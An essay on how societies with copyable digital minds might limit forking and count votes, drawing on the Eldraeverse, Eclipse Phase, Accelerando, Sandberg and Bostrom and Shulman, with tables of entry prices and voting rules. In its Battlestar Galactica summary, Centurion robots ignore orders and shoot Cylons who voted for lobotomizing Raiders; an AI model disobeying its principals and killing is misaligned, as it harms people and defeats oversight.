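The Empire in Alistair Young's Eldraeverse has a more flexible system. The Fifth Amendment to *The Imperial Charter* allows it to restrict the creation of any "sophont", the setting's word for a being with the mind of a person. The amendment covers ordinary reproduction, biological cloning, "duplication of mind-state vector" and any other method. A mind-state vector is in effect a complete record of a mind, so duplicating one and running the copy is forking. Citizens may still move their minds into new bodies or machines, but that right does not override limits on reproduction.

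The Empire may use this power to protect public health or the being that someone wants to create. New minds often cannot defend their own rights, and under the amendment nobody should exist as an instrument for somebody else. The government first used the power against genetic disease, and later against unfit parents, unfit circumstances, self-duplication and autohegemonization (runaway self-copying).

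In an online discussion with Specialist290, one of his readers, Young explained why copying can be a health problem (Young and Specialist290 2016). He said that a little self-copying does no harm, but trouble starts when a significant part of the population shares both its genes and its "memotype", roughly the mental equivalent of a genotype. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar danger for digital minds. An attacker could experiment on one copy to find its psychological weaknesses, learn how to exploit them, and then use the same method on all the others. If one Bexley would fall for a forged letter from the harbour master, 16,383 more might too. The Empire therefore has a reason to limit large lineages even if they never vote.

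But public health is a loose standard. The amendment gives no figure for how many forks are too many, and the government has already stretched the standard from genetic disease to unfit parents. An official who disliked a lineage's politics could easily decide that the lineage was unhealthy.

The Empire is much kinder to an illegal fork than Transhuman Space's America is. Under the Charter, every sophont in the Empire owns its own body and work, even if its maker broke the law. If the government refuses citizenship to someone a citizen created, it must publish its reasons and allow an appeal. The punishment falls on the maker. A citizen who commits a felony loses citizenship, so if the Empire makes illegal copying a felony, Bexley could lose hers by forking without permission. That would deter many people from making one fork, but it would do less to deter somebody willing to give up one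 citizenship to create a thousand potential citizens.

### What an entry price protects

Even a legal fork does not become a citizen until she or someone else pays the market price for her one share in the Empire. Citizens' children must buy shares too, so the same rule applies to all minds, however they came into existence. Citizens cannot transfer their shares, but the Empire buys them back when a citizen dies or renounces citizenship. Shareholders receive equal dividends from any surplus the state earns from sources other than service fees.

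The Charter's section on shares does not explain how a share that nobody can trade gets a market price. A reasonable price would be the amount of money needed to produce one citizen's dividend. Suppose Bexley's town adopts the system and pays its monthly 10 million out of a 4 billion investment fund that earns 3 percent a year. Each of the 10,000 citizens receives 1,000 a month, and each citizen's part of the fund is worth 400,000. Then 16,383 forks join, and the town adds their payments to the fund.

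| Price of a share | Total paid by the forks | Monthly dividend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 379 |
| 100,000 | 1.64 billion | 534 |
| 200,000 | 3.28 billion | 690 |
| 400,000 | 6.55 billion | 1,000 |
| 600,000 | 9.83 billion | 1,310 |

At 400,000, the newcomers add exactly enough to pay for their own dividends. In general, if a fund of *F* supports *n* citizens, the right price is *F*/*n*, which keeps the dividend the same no matter how many people join. When *m* people join at that price, the fund grows to *F* + *mF*/*n*, which is still *F*/*n* for each of the *n* + *m* citizens.

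The town has to keep the money invested to prevent the monthly dividend from falling, but the Charter's section on shares does not require this. If the town paid out the 6.55 billion immediately, everyone would receive about 248,000, and the monthly dividend would then fall to 379, the same as if the forks had paid nothing.

An entry price is much less useful for protecting votes. The Bexleys have 62 percent of them at every price in the table. The price can, however, make a majority take longer to reach for people who live on wages. Bexley could save for one fork's share in about eight years and four months if she earned the 3,000 a month that clients paid before copying drove down fees, with a dividend of 1,000 and running costs of 5. If all her forks did the same, the lineage would need more than a century to outnumber the rest of the town, while a billionaire with 4 billion to spare could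 do it in an afternoon.

The billionaire might even get the money back. After the election, the forks could renounce their citizenship and sell their shares to the state at the current price. Until then, their dividends would make up for the interest that the 4 billion could have earned elsewhere. The forks could not become citizens again without the Senate's permission, but the billionaire could use the refunded money to make new ones for the next election.

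Buying a majority could even be profitable if the majority could vote the town's whole fund to itself. After 9,999 forks had paid for their shares, the fund would hold almost 8 billion, and the billionaire's lineage would double its money by taking it. In the Empire, the Charter prevents this by requiring strictly proportional dividends, but the price protects the treasury only as long as the majority cannot change that rule.

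The Empire's system of government doesn't solve the problem either. In his exchange with Specialist290, Young says that parties in other states have duplicated their voters, but that this isn't really a problem for the Empire, which doesn't work that way. Citizens of the Empire have a duty, which the Charter calls sortition, to serve in the Senate or local assemblies when chosen by lot. They also vote in plebiscites. If every citizen had an equal chance of selection, a lineage with 62 percent of the citizens would on average fill 62 percent of the seats, and it would have the same share of plebiscite votes. The Empire depends on its limits on copying and its entry price to stop any lineage from growing that large.

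Its entrance tests would not stop forks, because a new fork of a citizen can pass any test that the citizen could pass. Applicants must be rational and mentally stable, and they must understand the Charter and the Imperial language. The Senate may also reject applicants for security reasons or "philosophical incompatibility", which could keep out lineages that are hostile or merely unpopular.

The poorest digital minds, forks on machine-subsistence wages, could never save enough to buy a share. They would remain resident non-citizens, who have citizens' rights only "by courtesy". The government can restrict those rights for public order or safety. It can also expel non-citizens by due process if it first gives them a chance to become citizens, but that chance is of little use to those who cannot afford a share. The Empire could thus keep its electorate small and still have a huge population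 without political power.

### Bonds, quotas and slower births

The upkeep bond that Shulman and Bostrom suggest takes effect earlier than an entry price, because the parent must post the money before the child exists. If Bexley costs 5 a month to run, and investments earn 3 percent a year, a bond of 2,000 would keep a fork running indefinitely. A human child who needs 600 a month for eighteen years would cost 129,600, ignoring interest. A rule that treated everybody alike would therefore demand about 65 times as much from human parents, even though they don't reproduce quickly. A fair law would probably have to exempt anyone who has children at a human pace.

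A bond of 2,000 could protect the treasury if the government paid people according to need. It would fail if every citizen received 1,000 a month, because each fork would collect more than its bond within three months. To cover that payment forever, the bond would have to be 400,000, the same as the price of a share in the town's fund.

The bond also makes votes very cheap. Bonds for enough forks to form a majority in Bexley's town would total about 20 million, while the town pays out 120 million a year. Votes could be cheaper still if forks ran slowly. In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel raises the possibility that, if computing is expensive, an AI that wants many duplicates could save money by running them at a hundredth of normal speed. At a hundredth of the running cost, each slow fork would need a bond of only 20, and a majority would cost about 200,000. The town could prevent this by charging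 the same bond for every mind, whatever its speed.

Under a quota, nobody can buy more births than the government allows. If the town issued 100 permits a year, even someone who bought every one would need about a century to outnumber the existing residents. Falling computer prices would not change that, although they would make a fixed charge on new minds less of a deterrent. Deciding who gets the permits is harder. An auction would favour the rich, and a lottery could leave people waiting most of their lives to have a child.

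A quota should cover all new minds, because forks are not always easy to tell from children. *New in Draft* describes possibilities between copying an adult and raising a baby. For example, parents might choose a ready-made adolescent mind from a library and adjust it to their taste. If the law limited only exact copies, someone could change Bexley's taste in music before starting each fork and claim to have made a new person. Philosophers are starting to work on how far such limits can go. Schwitzgebel cites, and has written a reply to, an unpublished manuscript by Luke Roelofs on restricting the reproductive rights of AI persons.

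A society could also make birth slow. Schwitzgebel imagines AI parents who blend their own initial settings, with some variation, to create an infant that matures slowly in their care. He compares this with "orphanogenesis" in the work of Greg Egan, whose novel *Diaspora* (1997) includes a polis, or community of digital minds, that creates new citizens. If every citizen had to start as an infant, nobody could produce a thousand loyal adults the night before an election. Schwitzgebel calls the general approach the Policy of Humanlike Design, since it gives AI people reproductive lives that suit existing institutions. But adult digital minds are still software, so slow births protect elections only if the society also prevents people from copying them. If a single institution makes all the new citizens, whoever controls it can influence how the next generation will vote.

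### Minds made in secret

Strict limits could leave some digital minds worse off. If every instance automatically had full rights, the government would have to keep the number of legal instances low. Copies would still be useful to anyone with the computers to run them, so people would make them illegally. This could create a large population of unlicensed minds without rights, or a hidden one that the police hunted down. Copyright law has not stopped people from pirating films and music, and they would have more reason to copy a skilled worker, who is worth much more than a film.

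An illegal fork would be especially profitable because she could not go to court. At the old rate of 3,000 a month, whoever held her could keep almost 36,000 a year after paying for her computer. A quota might even help keep the rate up by keeping legal accountants scarce.

"Size", a short story in the magazine *Strange Horizons*, has a black market of this kind. Pirate websites help people run illegal simulated minds, or "sims". Most users want their sims to write for them, but one asks for software to add a torture chamber. Pressure on the sites seems to be having some effect, since most now appear to be in South America, although the main character, Jason, is sure that Americans still run most of them from home. He wonders whether he is a sim himself, then decides that nobody hates him enough to spend that much money. The high cost of computing protects potential victims in the story,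 but this protection would weaken as computers became cheaper.

*Ten arguments for digital minds governance* makes the case that if digital minds deserve legal protection, a state can allow only as many as it can protect. A low limit would make it easier to look after every legal mind, but would also give people more reason to make illegal ones.

Bostrom and Shulman would answer the black-market objection with inspections. They warn that someone could create, imprison or murder a digital mind inside a computer without anyone outside noticing, and they think society may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. They propose a digital inspector that would forget what it had seen, and the government could publish its source code so that anyone could check that it does. They admit that wider use of encryption might still make some things easier to hide.

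Such searches would be difficult to carry out in the Eldraeverse, where the Charter protects citizens' minds, homes and data unless the authorities have probable cause or there is an immediate threat to public safety. A government could inspect a computer after someone reported a secret fork, but it could not routinely search every house for one. A country with 100 million private computers might also need an enormous force of digital inspectors, and the quickest way to create one would be to copy a good inspector thousands of times. The inspectors enforcing the limits on lineages might then form the largest lineage in the country, and the government would have to decide whether they could vote.

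A harsher law might discourage people from making secret forks, for example by transferring the maker's property and vote to the illegal fork. This might frighten someone tempted to make just one. It would be less of a threat to Robo-Elon if he thought of his duplicates as himself, because he would still see the fortune as his own. If an ordinary citizen made a hundred forks, each would get a hundredth of her property, possibly too little to live on.

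A ban on forking would be easier to enforce if illegal forks had a reason to come forward. In the America of Transhuman Space, a fork who goes to the police can expect them to destroy her, so she will probably help her captor hide her. Under the Charter, she owns her body and her work from the start, so she has good reason to report him. But if she also got an immediate vote, a candidate could make ten thousand illegal forks and have them turn themselves in the week before an election. The Empire avoids this because the fork would be free at once but would still have to apply for citizenship and buy a share.

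## Whether a fork becomes a citizen

Even a society that limits copying has to decide the legal status of a fork who already exists. The law could treat her as her original's property, as a dependent, as part of one legal person with her original, or as a citizen with her own vote. In the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, rival governments treat forks differently, so a fork's rights depend on where she is. Posthuman Studios' *Multiplicity and Synthesis* (2022), a fourteen-page supplement to the game, is entirely about forks and group minds.

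### Backups of people who were still alive

Eclipse Phase takes place ten years after the Fall, a war in which self-improving AIs called TITANs ruined the Earth and humanity lost 95 percent of its population. Many survivors escaped only as bodiless data. According to the game's *Forking*, the space colonies, or habitats, took in these refugees after losing the records that could have shown who they were. The habitats started thousands of backups, believing the originals were dead, but the originals turned out to be alive.

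When the habitats began to share data again, originals and their forks claimed the same names and belongings. Some originals could not prove who they were and lost everything to their own backups. Some forks had been running for months or years by then and refused to merge. Originals and forks, sometimes together, sued the companies that had stored the backups. For years, the cases clogged the courts of the inner system, which includes Venus, the Moon and Mars. In hundreds of disputes, the fork was forced to merge, fled from bounty hunters, or survived a legal battle only by taking a new identity.

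Inner-system lawmakers responded by restricting almost all forking that lasted more than a few days, to prevent another wave of disputes over identity and property. The time limits also keep forks from voting, but only as a side effect, since nobody in this history mentions elections. In the game, the bioconservatives are the ones who worry about numbers. They oppose uploading, cloning and AI as well as forking, and some of them fear that soulless copies will soon overrun everyone else. According to Eclipse Phase's *Social Movements*, the Jovian Republic was based on bioconservative principles, and its supporters think that only strict control of technology can prevent another Fall.

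Individual habitats vary, but the main legal systems work as follows.

| Government | What a fork is | How long she may run | How she becomes a citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary Consortium and Lunar-Lagrange Alliance | Her original's property | Usually 24 to 48 hours | No general procedure, though some habitats recognize forks who have changed enough |
| Morningstar Constellation (Venus) | Her original's property | 48 hours | She applies after a week, with her original's permission |
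| Titanian Commonwealth | A dependent with some rights | No limit | She applies for emancipation |
| Anarchists and Extropians | Usually a separate person, if she is an exact copy | No limit | There is no state to apply to |
| Jovian Republic | Illegal | Not at all | She cannot |

### The 0.1 percent rule

In a typical Consortium habitat, Bexley would have to register her fork as soon as the fork started running. The fork would carry an ID that stopped her from travelling or spending money without Bexley's authorization. It would be a crime for Bexley to lose track of the fork and not report it. After 48 hours the authorities could delete the fork, and some habitats require forks to carry software that does this automatically.

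Other habitats measure change instead of time. Once a fork's "ego map", a record of her mind, differs from her original's by more than 0.1 percent, she counts as a different person. This test is more sensible than a time limit, because a fork who spends a month stamping forms may change less than one who spends a night in an emergency room. But the difference also grows when the original changes. If the hospital Bexley slept for a week while the ferry Bexley married a deckhand and moved to another town, the hospital Bexley might cross the threshold without having done anything.

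A threshold can also make it impossible to count people consistently. Suppose there are Bexleys at the ferry office, the hospital and the school. The hospital Bexley differs from each of the others by 0.08 percent, which is below the threshold, so she is the same person as both of them. The other two differ by 0.12 percent, which is above it, so they are two people, and no headcount is consistent with all three comparisons.

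Comparing each fork only with the first Bexley would avoid the puzzle but create a loophole. Bexley could make one fork, wait until the fork had changed by 0.2 percent, and then copy that fork a thousand times. Every copy would differ enough from Bexley to count as somebody else, though the copies would be identical to one another. A stricter law could require each new citizen to differ from every citizen already in her lineage. For the 16,384 Bexleys, that would take about 134 million comparisons, which a computer could manage. But the law would only delay a lineage whose members were willing to spend some time apart.

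In the game, crossing the threshold rarely helps a fork much. Some habitats delete her or force her to merge with her original, and she often loses some of her memories in the merge. Others treat her as a separate person and then detain her on charges of entering the habitat illegally and stealing the air and power she has used, while her original faces heavy fines.

### One fork on Titan and on Venus

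Eclipse Phase's *Saturn* describes a Commonwealth of 60 million people on Titan, Saturn's largest moon. A fork made there is a dependent of the person who made it, with civil rights and protection from abuse, and can remain one indefinitely. The fork can later apply for emancipation, and if the application succeeds, it becomes a citizen in its own right.

On Venus, the same fork would be Bexley's property and would have to merge with her by noon on Wednesday. But an exact copy who has run for more than a week may apply for citizenship if her original approves. If the fork missed the deadline, she would run illegally for five days with no way to become legal. The authorities could merge her with Bexley if they found her on Thursday, but she could give them an application if they didn't find her until the following Tuesday, so the law rewards people for breaking it without being caught.

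The game's books differ on what she would gain. The main rules, in Eclipse Phase's *Forking & Merging*, offer "limited personhood status". The later account describes citizenship and a complete legal separation, after which neither Bexley would owe the other anything and the fork would lose any claim to the savings she remembers earning. But according to *Inner System Polities*, Venusian habitats pay all their citizens a basic income, and each habitat sends one member to the governing Star Council for every 100,000 citizens. If forks become full citizens, approving their applications affects everyone else on Venus.

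The original's consent is a poor test of whether a fork should become a citizen. If Bexley wants to win an election, she will approve any number of forks, since they all agree with her. If she is living off a fork's wages, or has quarrelled with the fork about the deckhands, she has good reason to refuse. The rule admits the loyal forks who could swing an election and keeps out the independent ones who most need protection from their originals. It may also tempt a desperate fork to violence. Some forks in the game have disposed of their originals and taken their places, so they no longer need permission.

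Titan's procedure is much better for a fork who has fallen out with her original, because she can start it herself. It does nothing to stop loyal forks from becoming citizens, since they can fill in a form just as easily. It also relies on the fork wanting to leave, and people in the game commonly edit their forks to accept deletion.

An original can also avoid the question by making a worse copy. Many forks in the game are "betas", which people cut down so that nobody will consider them the original's equal. Most betas have no memories more than a year old. The Venusian procedure covers only exact copies, so an employer who was afraid of losing workers could use betas instead. Similarly, partial copies in Orion's Arm have "virtual rights", which they can exercise for convenience but which belong to the person they came from.

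The Lunar-Lagrange Alliance, a group of habitats on and around the Moon, goes further in letting originals decide for their forks. In Eclipse Phase's *Shelby v. Shelby*, the Alliance's highest court held that an original may sign a contract of indentured labour for a fork who does not exist yet. Bexley could sell five years of a fork's work, keep the payment and go home. The fork would remember signing, which looks like consent, but Bexley signed knowing that somebody else would do the work. Tossing a coin after the split to decide who serves would be fairer, because Bexley would then bargain knowing she might have to serve. The ruling disgusts the public, and most companies avoid these contracts because they expect governments to cancel them.

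### From one citizen to a council seat

An emancipated fork on Venus is legally an original, so she can approve forks of her own. If Bexley and every new citizen in her lineage made one fork a week and approved the fork as soon as possible, the lineage would have 131,072 members after seventeen weeks, enough for a seat on the Star Council if they all lived in one habitat. Bexley could also make 99,999 forks at once and qualify for the seat in just over a week, if she could hide them all for five days. The Council controls the agencies that grant citizenship, so a lineage with enough seats could make it easier for its next generation to become citizens.

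Many forks of a single AI may already be citizens of Venus. Eclipse Phase's *New Life* describes families of AIs that descend from one mind, and perhaps the largest consists of forks of an AI called Abel-3. Venus gives AIs full citizenship but treats forks as property, and an Abel-3 seems to be both an AI and a fork. If the law on AIs takes priority, the 48-hour limit applies only to forks of people who did not begin as AIs.

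A large lineage need not vote as a bloc. At least once, two separated forks on Venus have run against each other for office. But two rivals from a competitive lineage are weak evidence of how 100,000 forks would vote if their original made them to win an election.

Titan places no limit on forking, so its main protection may be slow paperwork. If officials approved 100 emancipations a day, a single lineage would need more than 1,600 years to add 60 million citizens, but if they automated the process and approved a million a day, it would need two months. The cost of bodies might also slow emancipation. The Alexandrian, a gaming website, describes a Titanian policy of "one body for every mind" that benefits AI citizens. If it also covers emancipated forks, the Commonwealth must supply a body for each successful application. Computers and bodies are scarce in most habitats, and people resent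 anyone who runs several instances.

In the game, a movement called the survivalists argues that humanity should rebuild its numbers quickly by having skilled people make permanent forks and spread them across the Solar System and beyond. A few survivalists would copy the population of entire habitats. An election would be in more danger if only skilled people forked, because they would gain voting power. If all 60 million Titanians forked once, every lineage would keep its share of the vote, although the Commonwealth would have twice as many people to house.

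Extropians, who live by private contract, have no limits on forking and no electorate to protect. In the forum discussion where DataPacRat proposed numbering copies like software versions, another player, Arenamontanus, suggested how they might handle forks. When a client forks, her contract with a security company would pass to one "prime" fork, and the other would have the right to open an identical contract. A sensible person would also sign an agreement before forking on how to divide her possessions. Extra forks would have little political effect, because people influence affairs through the shares they own, what they buy and what they persuade others to think. A thousand penniless forks couldn't take over the society, but poor people who had never forked would also have very little power.

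### One legal person with many bodies

All of these governments decide about each fork separately. In *Copy Rights*, Sandberg also considers treating an original and her copies as a unit. He discusses life, property and guilt, not voting, but each of his arrangements would affect an election differently.

| Arrangement | The fork's position | Likely effect on the electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal persons | She has the same rights as her original, including to their property | Every fork adds a voter |
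| One shared legal person | She has an equal say over everything they own | The lineage counts once until its members separate |
| Rights held by the group | She has no rights of her own | The lineage always counts once |
| Right to life only | Nobody may delete her against her wishes, but she may own nothing | No new voters, if the right to life is all she has |
| Greater rights for the original | She has whatever rights the law leaves to copies | No new voters, if only originals vote |

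Sandberg compares the shared legal person to a corporation. This arrangement would discourage people from making many forks, because Bexley could lose control of her own savings as soon as she had made two. If the forks at the hospital and the school wanted to spend the money on a house, they would outvote her. But members who part ways can split the corporation by ordinary legal means. If each departing member became a citizen, a thousand Bexleys could file for separation the month before an election, and the town would have the same problem as Titan.

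Sandberg uses the word "dividual" for a group of copies that holds its rights collectively. A dividual counts as one citizen however many copies it contains, so it cannot gain votes by growing. But its members have little protection as individuals. Anyone who illegally erased the Bexley at the hospital would be guilty only of vandalism, and a court could lawfully erase her as a "physical fine" for something another Bexley had done. This might be tolerable five minutes after the split, when she would lose almost nothing that the others did not also remember, but after ten years of separate life it would be an execution.

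Giving a fork only a right to life is much kinder than giving her no rights, and it adds no voters. But a fork who cannot own property depends on someone else for the computer she runs on. Her original might be forbidden to delete her but still be free to keep her working without pay.

### Debts that follow a copy home

If forks are separate people, it must be clear which debts each one owes. In Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), Amber faces this problem when she returns from an interstellar voyage as an upload after about twenty-eight years. Another version of her stayed at home, married, had a son, went bankrupt and died. The son, Sirhan, demands nearly twenty years of maintenance payments from the returned Amber. She has never met him or been involved with his father, although an instance of the father was on the ship with her.

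Sirhan's claim rests on a rule that makes all versions of a person "jointly and severally liable" for the debts of any one of them, so a creditor can demand the full amount from whichever version is available. Interest has been compounding in Earth time, to stop people from escaping their debts by travelling close to the speed of light. At 5 percent a year, a debt of 100,000 would grow to 392,000 in twenty-eight years. Sirhan could claim the ship several times over, and Amber cannot even afford bodies for her crew.

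The rule is meant to stop people from killing themselves temporarily to avoid bankruptcy. Suppose Bexley stores a backup in January, borrows and loses a million in February, and deletes herself in March. In April her backup starts up with her skills and none of her debts. DataPacRat proposed that forks should share responsibility for debts and crimes from before they split, but not for what one of them does afterwards. That seems fair for two forks leading separate lives, but it would let Bexley escape her debt, because she made the backup before taking the loan.

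A better rule would make a stored backup liable for the debts of the person she replaces, but exempt a running instance who was already living separately when the debt arose. Bexley would be liable under this rule, but Amber, who was awake on a spaceship at the time, would not. A debtor might keep a spare instance running slowly just to qualify, so a court would have to check that the spare had actually lived a separate life. Stross does not need to go into this at the family reunion, because a trust fund pays for the new bodies and Sirhan sets the lawsuit aside during his party.

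Punishment is harder to divide than debt. If Bexley robbed a bank and then forked, either instance could repay the money. DataPacRat thinks a prison sentence meant to deter crime or protect the public would probably have to apply in full to both. This would at least prevent a criminal from forking and sending only one copy to jail. Under Sandberg's group rights, the whole dividual would go to court even for a robbery that one member committed alone.

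The inner-system governments of Eclipse Phase hold the original responsible for whatever her forks do, which could discourage mass copying. If each fork had a 1 percent chance of causing 10,000 worth of damage in her first week, Bexley could expect to pay about 100,000 for a thousand forks. On Venus, however, her responsibility ends when the forks become citizens, so the deterrent disappears just when they can start to vote.

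### Protection first, a vote later

Campaigners for the rights of digital minds may prefer to leave such details until they have won. In *Yared Zerezghi*, from the Post-Self series of stories about uploads, a campaigner urges people to vote for upload rights in a referendum. He concedes that forking "presents new problems", but suggests that only conservatism has ever kept humanity from a solution.

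A two-day time limit protects the electorate at the fork's expense, and unlimited emancipation does the reverse. Titan comes closest to protecting both, because its dependents have legal protection from the day they begin to run, long before they can vote. The Commonwealth could keep that protection and limit the number of emancipations.

A lineage's growth would depend on whether the limit applied to each citizen or to the whole lineage. If every citizen could emancipate one fork a year, and each new citizen immediately got the same allowance, Bexley's lineage would double every year and pass 60 million after twenty-six years. If the whole lineage had to share one place a year, it would have twenty-seven citizens by then. But a shared allowance would require the Commonwealth to track an emancipated fork's ancestry forever, even though its law regards her as a separate, unique being.

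The Commonwealth would also have to limit how many forks are made. If Bexley made a thousand dependents and her lineage had one place a year, the last of them would wait a thousand years for a vote. The Commonwealth could avoid this by letting a lineage start a new fork only when it had a place for her. Those places would have to be scarce. If every Titanian's lineage used one a year, no lineage would gain on another, but the population would double in the first year. One place every thirty years would add about 2 million citizens a year, a little over 3 percent at first. That is fast by human standards, but the Commonwealth would know how many homes to build.

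## Ways of counting votes when voters are copies

A government that cannot control how many forks exist could still control how much each fork's vote counts, and the choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose Bexley moves to an island that then has 1,000 human citizens and 10 AI citizens, including her. Before the next election she makes 2,000 copies of herself. To save money, she runs the copies at a hundredth of normal speed but stays at full speed herself.

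| Rule | Votes held by Bexley's lineage | All votes | Lineage's share | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per instance | 2,001 | 3,010 | 66% | 33% |
| One vote per lineage | 1 | 1,010 | 0.1% | 99% |
| Votes in proportion to running speed | 21 | 1,030 | 2% | 97% |

The island has the same 3,010 minds in every row. In the last row, Bexley has one vote and each copy has a hundredth of a vote.

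### How a cheat would respond

If every instance has a vote, Bexley has made more copies than she needs for a majority. With 1,009 copies, her lineage would have had 1,010 votes, one more than everybody else on the island combined. If the other nine AIs defended themselves by making 2,000 copies each, no lineage would hold even a tenth of the votes, but the humans' share would fall to 5 percent. The rule is also unfair to any AI who could make copies but thinks doing so would be wrong.

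If each lineage has only one vote, a cheat who wants more has to hide the family connection. Bexley could start a fork on a computer abroad, give it a new name and a false story about the laboratory that built it, and bring it home as an immigrant. A cheat could also dilute someone else's vote by copying her. If the members of a lineage divide their vote equally, an enemy who steals a copy of Bexley's mind and starts 2,000 instances of it cuts her share to 1/2,001 of a vote. Bostrom and Shulman count involuntary copying among the crimes that a private computer could hide. The island could refuse to count forks that their original never authorized, but those forks would then have no vote at all, though they have done nothing wrong. Allowing one vote per lineage is also unfair to forks who have long since grown apart and still have to share.

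One argument for weighting votes by speed is that perhaps voters should have more say if they have to live under the result for longer. A mind that runs at ten times normal speed experiences a four-year government as forty years, while Bexley's slow copies experience it as about two weeks. Democracies do not usually accept this reasoning, and they give a ninety-year-old's vote the same weight as a twenty-year-old's.

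The main attraction of weighting votes by running speed is that copying alone gains no votes. Hardware that runs one instance at full speed can instead run a hundred at a hundredth of the speed, and the hundred would share one vote. Anyone who wants more votes has to buy more computing power, which a rich cheat would do. Doubling a mind's speed takes about twice the hardware, so twice the money buys about twice the votes. Shulman and Bostrom take this hardware estimate from Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a non-fiction scenario about an economy of uploads, and it holds until a mind is running much faster than a human.

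On the island, a lineage needs a combined speed of just over 1,009 times normal to outvote everyone else. If running an instance at normal speed costs 5 a month, a majority costs about 5,050 a month. It would cost about 170 if officials measured speed only on election day, and about 240,000 if they averaged it over the whole term, which is still very little for control of a government. Officials could also cap each mind at one vote, but Bexley would then run all her copies at normal speed and have 2,001 votes again. Weighting votes by speed disadvantages digital minds who run slowly because they are poor, and humans, who cannot speed up at any price.

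### One vote for each model of Cylon

In the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, the last surviving humans flee the Cylons, a civilization of machines. The Cylons who look human are copies of a few numbered models. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Six of One*, a fan-written guide to an episode from April 2008, one character mentions that each model has millions of copies. The Cylons nevertheless settle disputes with one vote per model, so the Sixes get one vote however many of them there are.

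The dispute in this episode begins after the Raiders, intelligent fighter craft, break off an attack on the human fleet. Natalie (a Six), a Two and an Eight tell a One that the Raiders must have detected the Final Five, a group of lost Cylons about whom the other models know almost nothing. The One replies that the Five could be anywhere except with the humans, and scolds the others for talking about them. He wants to lobotomize the Raiders so that they cannot refuse to fight again.

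The Ones, Fours and Fives vote for the operation, and the Twos, Sixes and Eights vote against it. Then Sharon "Boomer" Valerii, one of the Eights, sides with the Ones, and the plan passes. In *‘Battlestar’s’ frakking Cylon civil war!?*, a *Los Angeles Times* blog post from the next day, Phillips picked out the shocked response as the episode's key line: "No one has ever voted against their own model!" Natalie accuses the One of influencing Boomer, but the Fours begin operating anyway.

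Natalie later confronts a One, two Fours and two Fives at a table and asks them to change their minds. When they refuse, she calls in Centurions, the Cylons' robot soldiers. The One orders the Centurions to leave, but they ignore him. Natalie explains that her side has removed the devices that stopped them from reasoning. The Centurions object to lobotomizing Raiders and shoot everybody at the table who voted for it. Because dead Cylons can wake up in new bodies, Gizmodo's *Cylon Politics Get Out of Control*, another review from the time, questioned whether the shootings would make a difference. The quarrel grows into a civil war.

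It is not obvious why Boomer's vote counted. Suppose each model has 3 million copies. If a majority of its copies decides each model's vote, the Eights still oppose the plan by 2,999,999 to 1, and the models remain tied at three each. If each copy casts an equal fraction of its model's vote, the plan passes by about 3.0000003 votes to 2.9999997. It also passes if every copy has one full vote, by 9,000,001 to 8,999,999. Under either of the last two methods, a single Five changing sides would restore the tie. The Cylons let one copy in millions decide the question, apparently without ever having agreed that copies could vote separately.

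Voting by model works well only if the copies of a model never disagree. Once they do, a plan can pass even though most Cylons oppose it. If seven models voted, and four favoured a plan by 51 percent to 49 while the other three opposed it unanimously, the plan would win by four votes to three with the support of 29 percent of the population. The Eights had stopped being interchangeable well before the vote on the Raiders. One of them, Athena, was serving aboard the humans' flagship. Gizmodo points out that earlier episodes had shown Cylons going against the rest of their model, but never in an official vote.

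Under this system, a cheat gains nothing by making extra copies, but can remove a seventh of the votes by getting rid of a rival model. The Cylons had already done something like this when they "boxed" the Threes, switching off the whole model and putting its memories in storage. They did not do this to win this vote, but Battlestar Wiki observes that the Threes would have been the natural tiebreaker, and that the Cylons had no rules for a serious disagreement. They had managed without such rules because no earlier dispute had really tested them.

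Someone could also cheat by inventing an eighth model. If Bexley lived among the Cylons, one slightly altered fork with its own model number would help her far more than a million ordinary forks.

The rule gave the voting models equal votes, but it also left out the minds with the most at stake. The Raiders could think for themselves, and so could the Centurions once Natalie's side had removed the devices, but neither group had a vote on the lobotomies.

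Battlestar Wiki's guide to the later episode *Deadlock* traces the Cylons' majority voting to the Final Five. When an Eight asks the Five for a binding vote on whether to leave the human fleet, they vote as five individuals. Tory Foster and Galen Tyrol want to go, while Saul Tigh wants to stay and says the unconscious Sam Anders wanted this too. Ellen Tigh abstains and walks out, which leaves them deadlocked. She later votes to leave, but Saul still refuses to go.

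In *Battlestar Galactica*, the Five are quarrelsome, but a vote among them shows each individual's opinion. They taught majority voting to the other Cylon models, who applied this small-group procedure to a population of millions. Each model casts a single vote, so nobody can see how many Eights agree with Boomer.

### Dividing a vote between forks

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves share one vote with their copies. Unlike the Cylons' system, this lets copies disagree. If Bexley has one fork, Bexley and the fork could each cast half a vote, and their halves would cancel out when they disagree.

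The arithmetic depends on whose vote a new fork shares. Suppose the Bexley at the ferry office never forks again, while the Bexley at the hospital makes 1,999 more copies. If the whole lineage divides its vote equally, each member has 1/2,001, and the ferry Bexley loses almost all of her half through somebody else's decision. If each Bexley who forks divides only her own share with her copies, the ferry Bexley keeps her half, and the hospital Bexley and her copies have 1/4,000 each. This is fairer to the ferry Bexley. It also prevents anyone from weakening her vote by stealing a copy of her mind, provided that a stolen copy takes its share from the thief.

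Dividing votes this way keeps the total constant, so copying alone never changes the result of an election. The balance of votes changes only when someone changes her mind, or when a citizen is born or dies. Under the same principle, a human whose brain does not survive uploading would pass her vote to the upload, and a human who was still alive afterwards would have to share it.

If a deleted fork's share of the vote went back to her maker, the ferry Bexley could double her vote by having the hospital Bexley erased. It would be safer to let the share lapse, as a human's vote does when she dies. But then an honest citizen who made a fork for a week's work, and let the fork end as both had planned, would have half a vote for the rest of her life. If the fork merged back into her instead, the missing half could be restored, because the fork's memories would survive in somebody who still votes.

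A rule for passing votes from original to copy leaves an obvious gap because it does not cover new minds, which a company could build from scratch as a voting bloc. The gap closes only if making a new mind and predicting how it will vote are at least as slow, expensive and unreliable as raising a human child.

### When forks need separate votes

The two Bexleys lose almost nothing by sharing a vote just after they split, which is also when extra votes would be most useful to a cheat. Since forks diverge, a sensible law would give them one shared vote at first and separate votes later, though it is much harder to say when the change should happen.

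Bostrom and Shulman point out that we hold people responsible for what they did long ago, although two instances of an AI may be more alike than one human at widely separated ages. This suggests that the point at which copies count as separate voters might come quite late. Bexley and her week-old fork have more in common than a woman of seventy has with herself at twenty. But the two Bexleys want different things from the same election, which cannot happen between the woman's younger and older selves.

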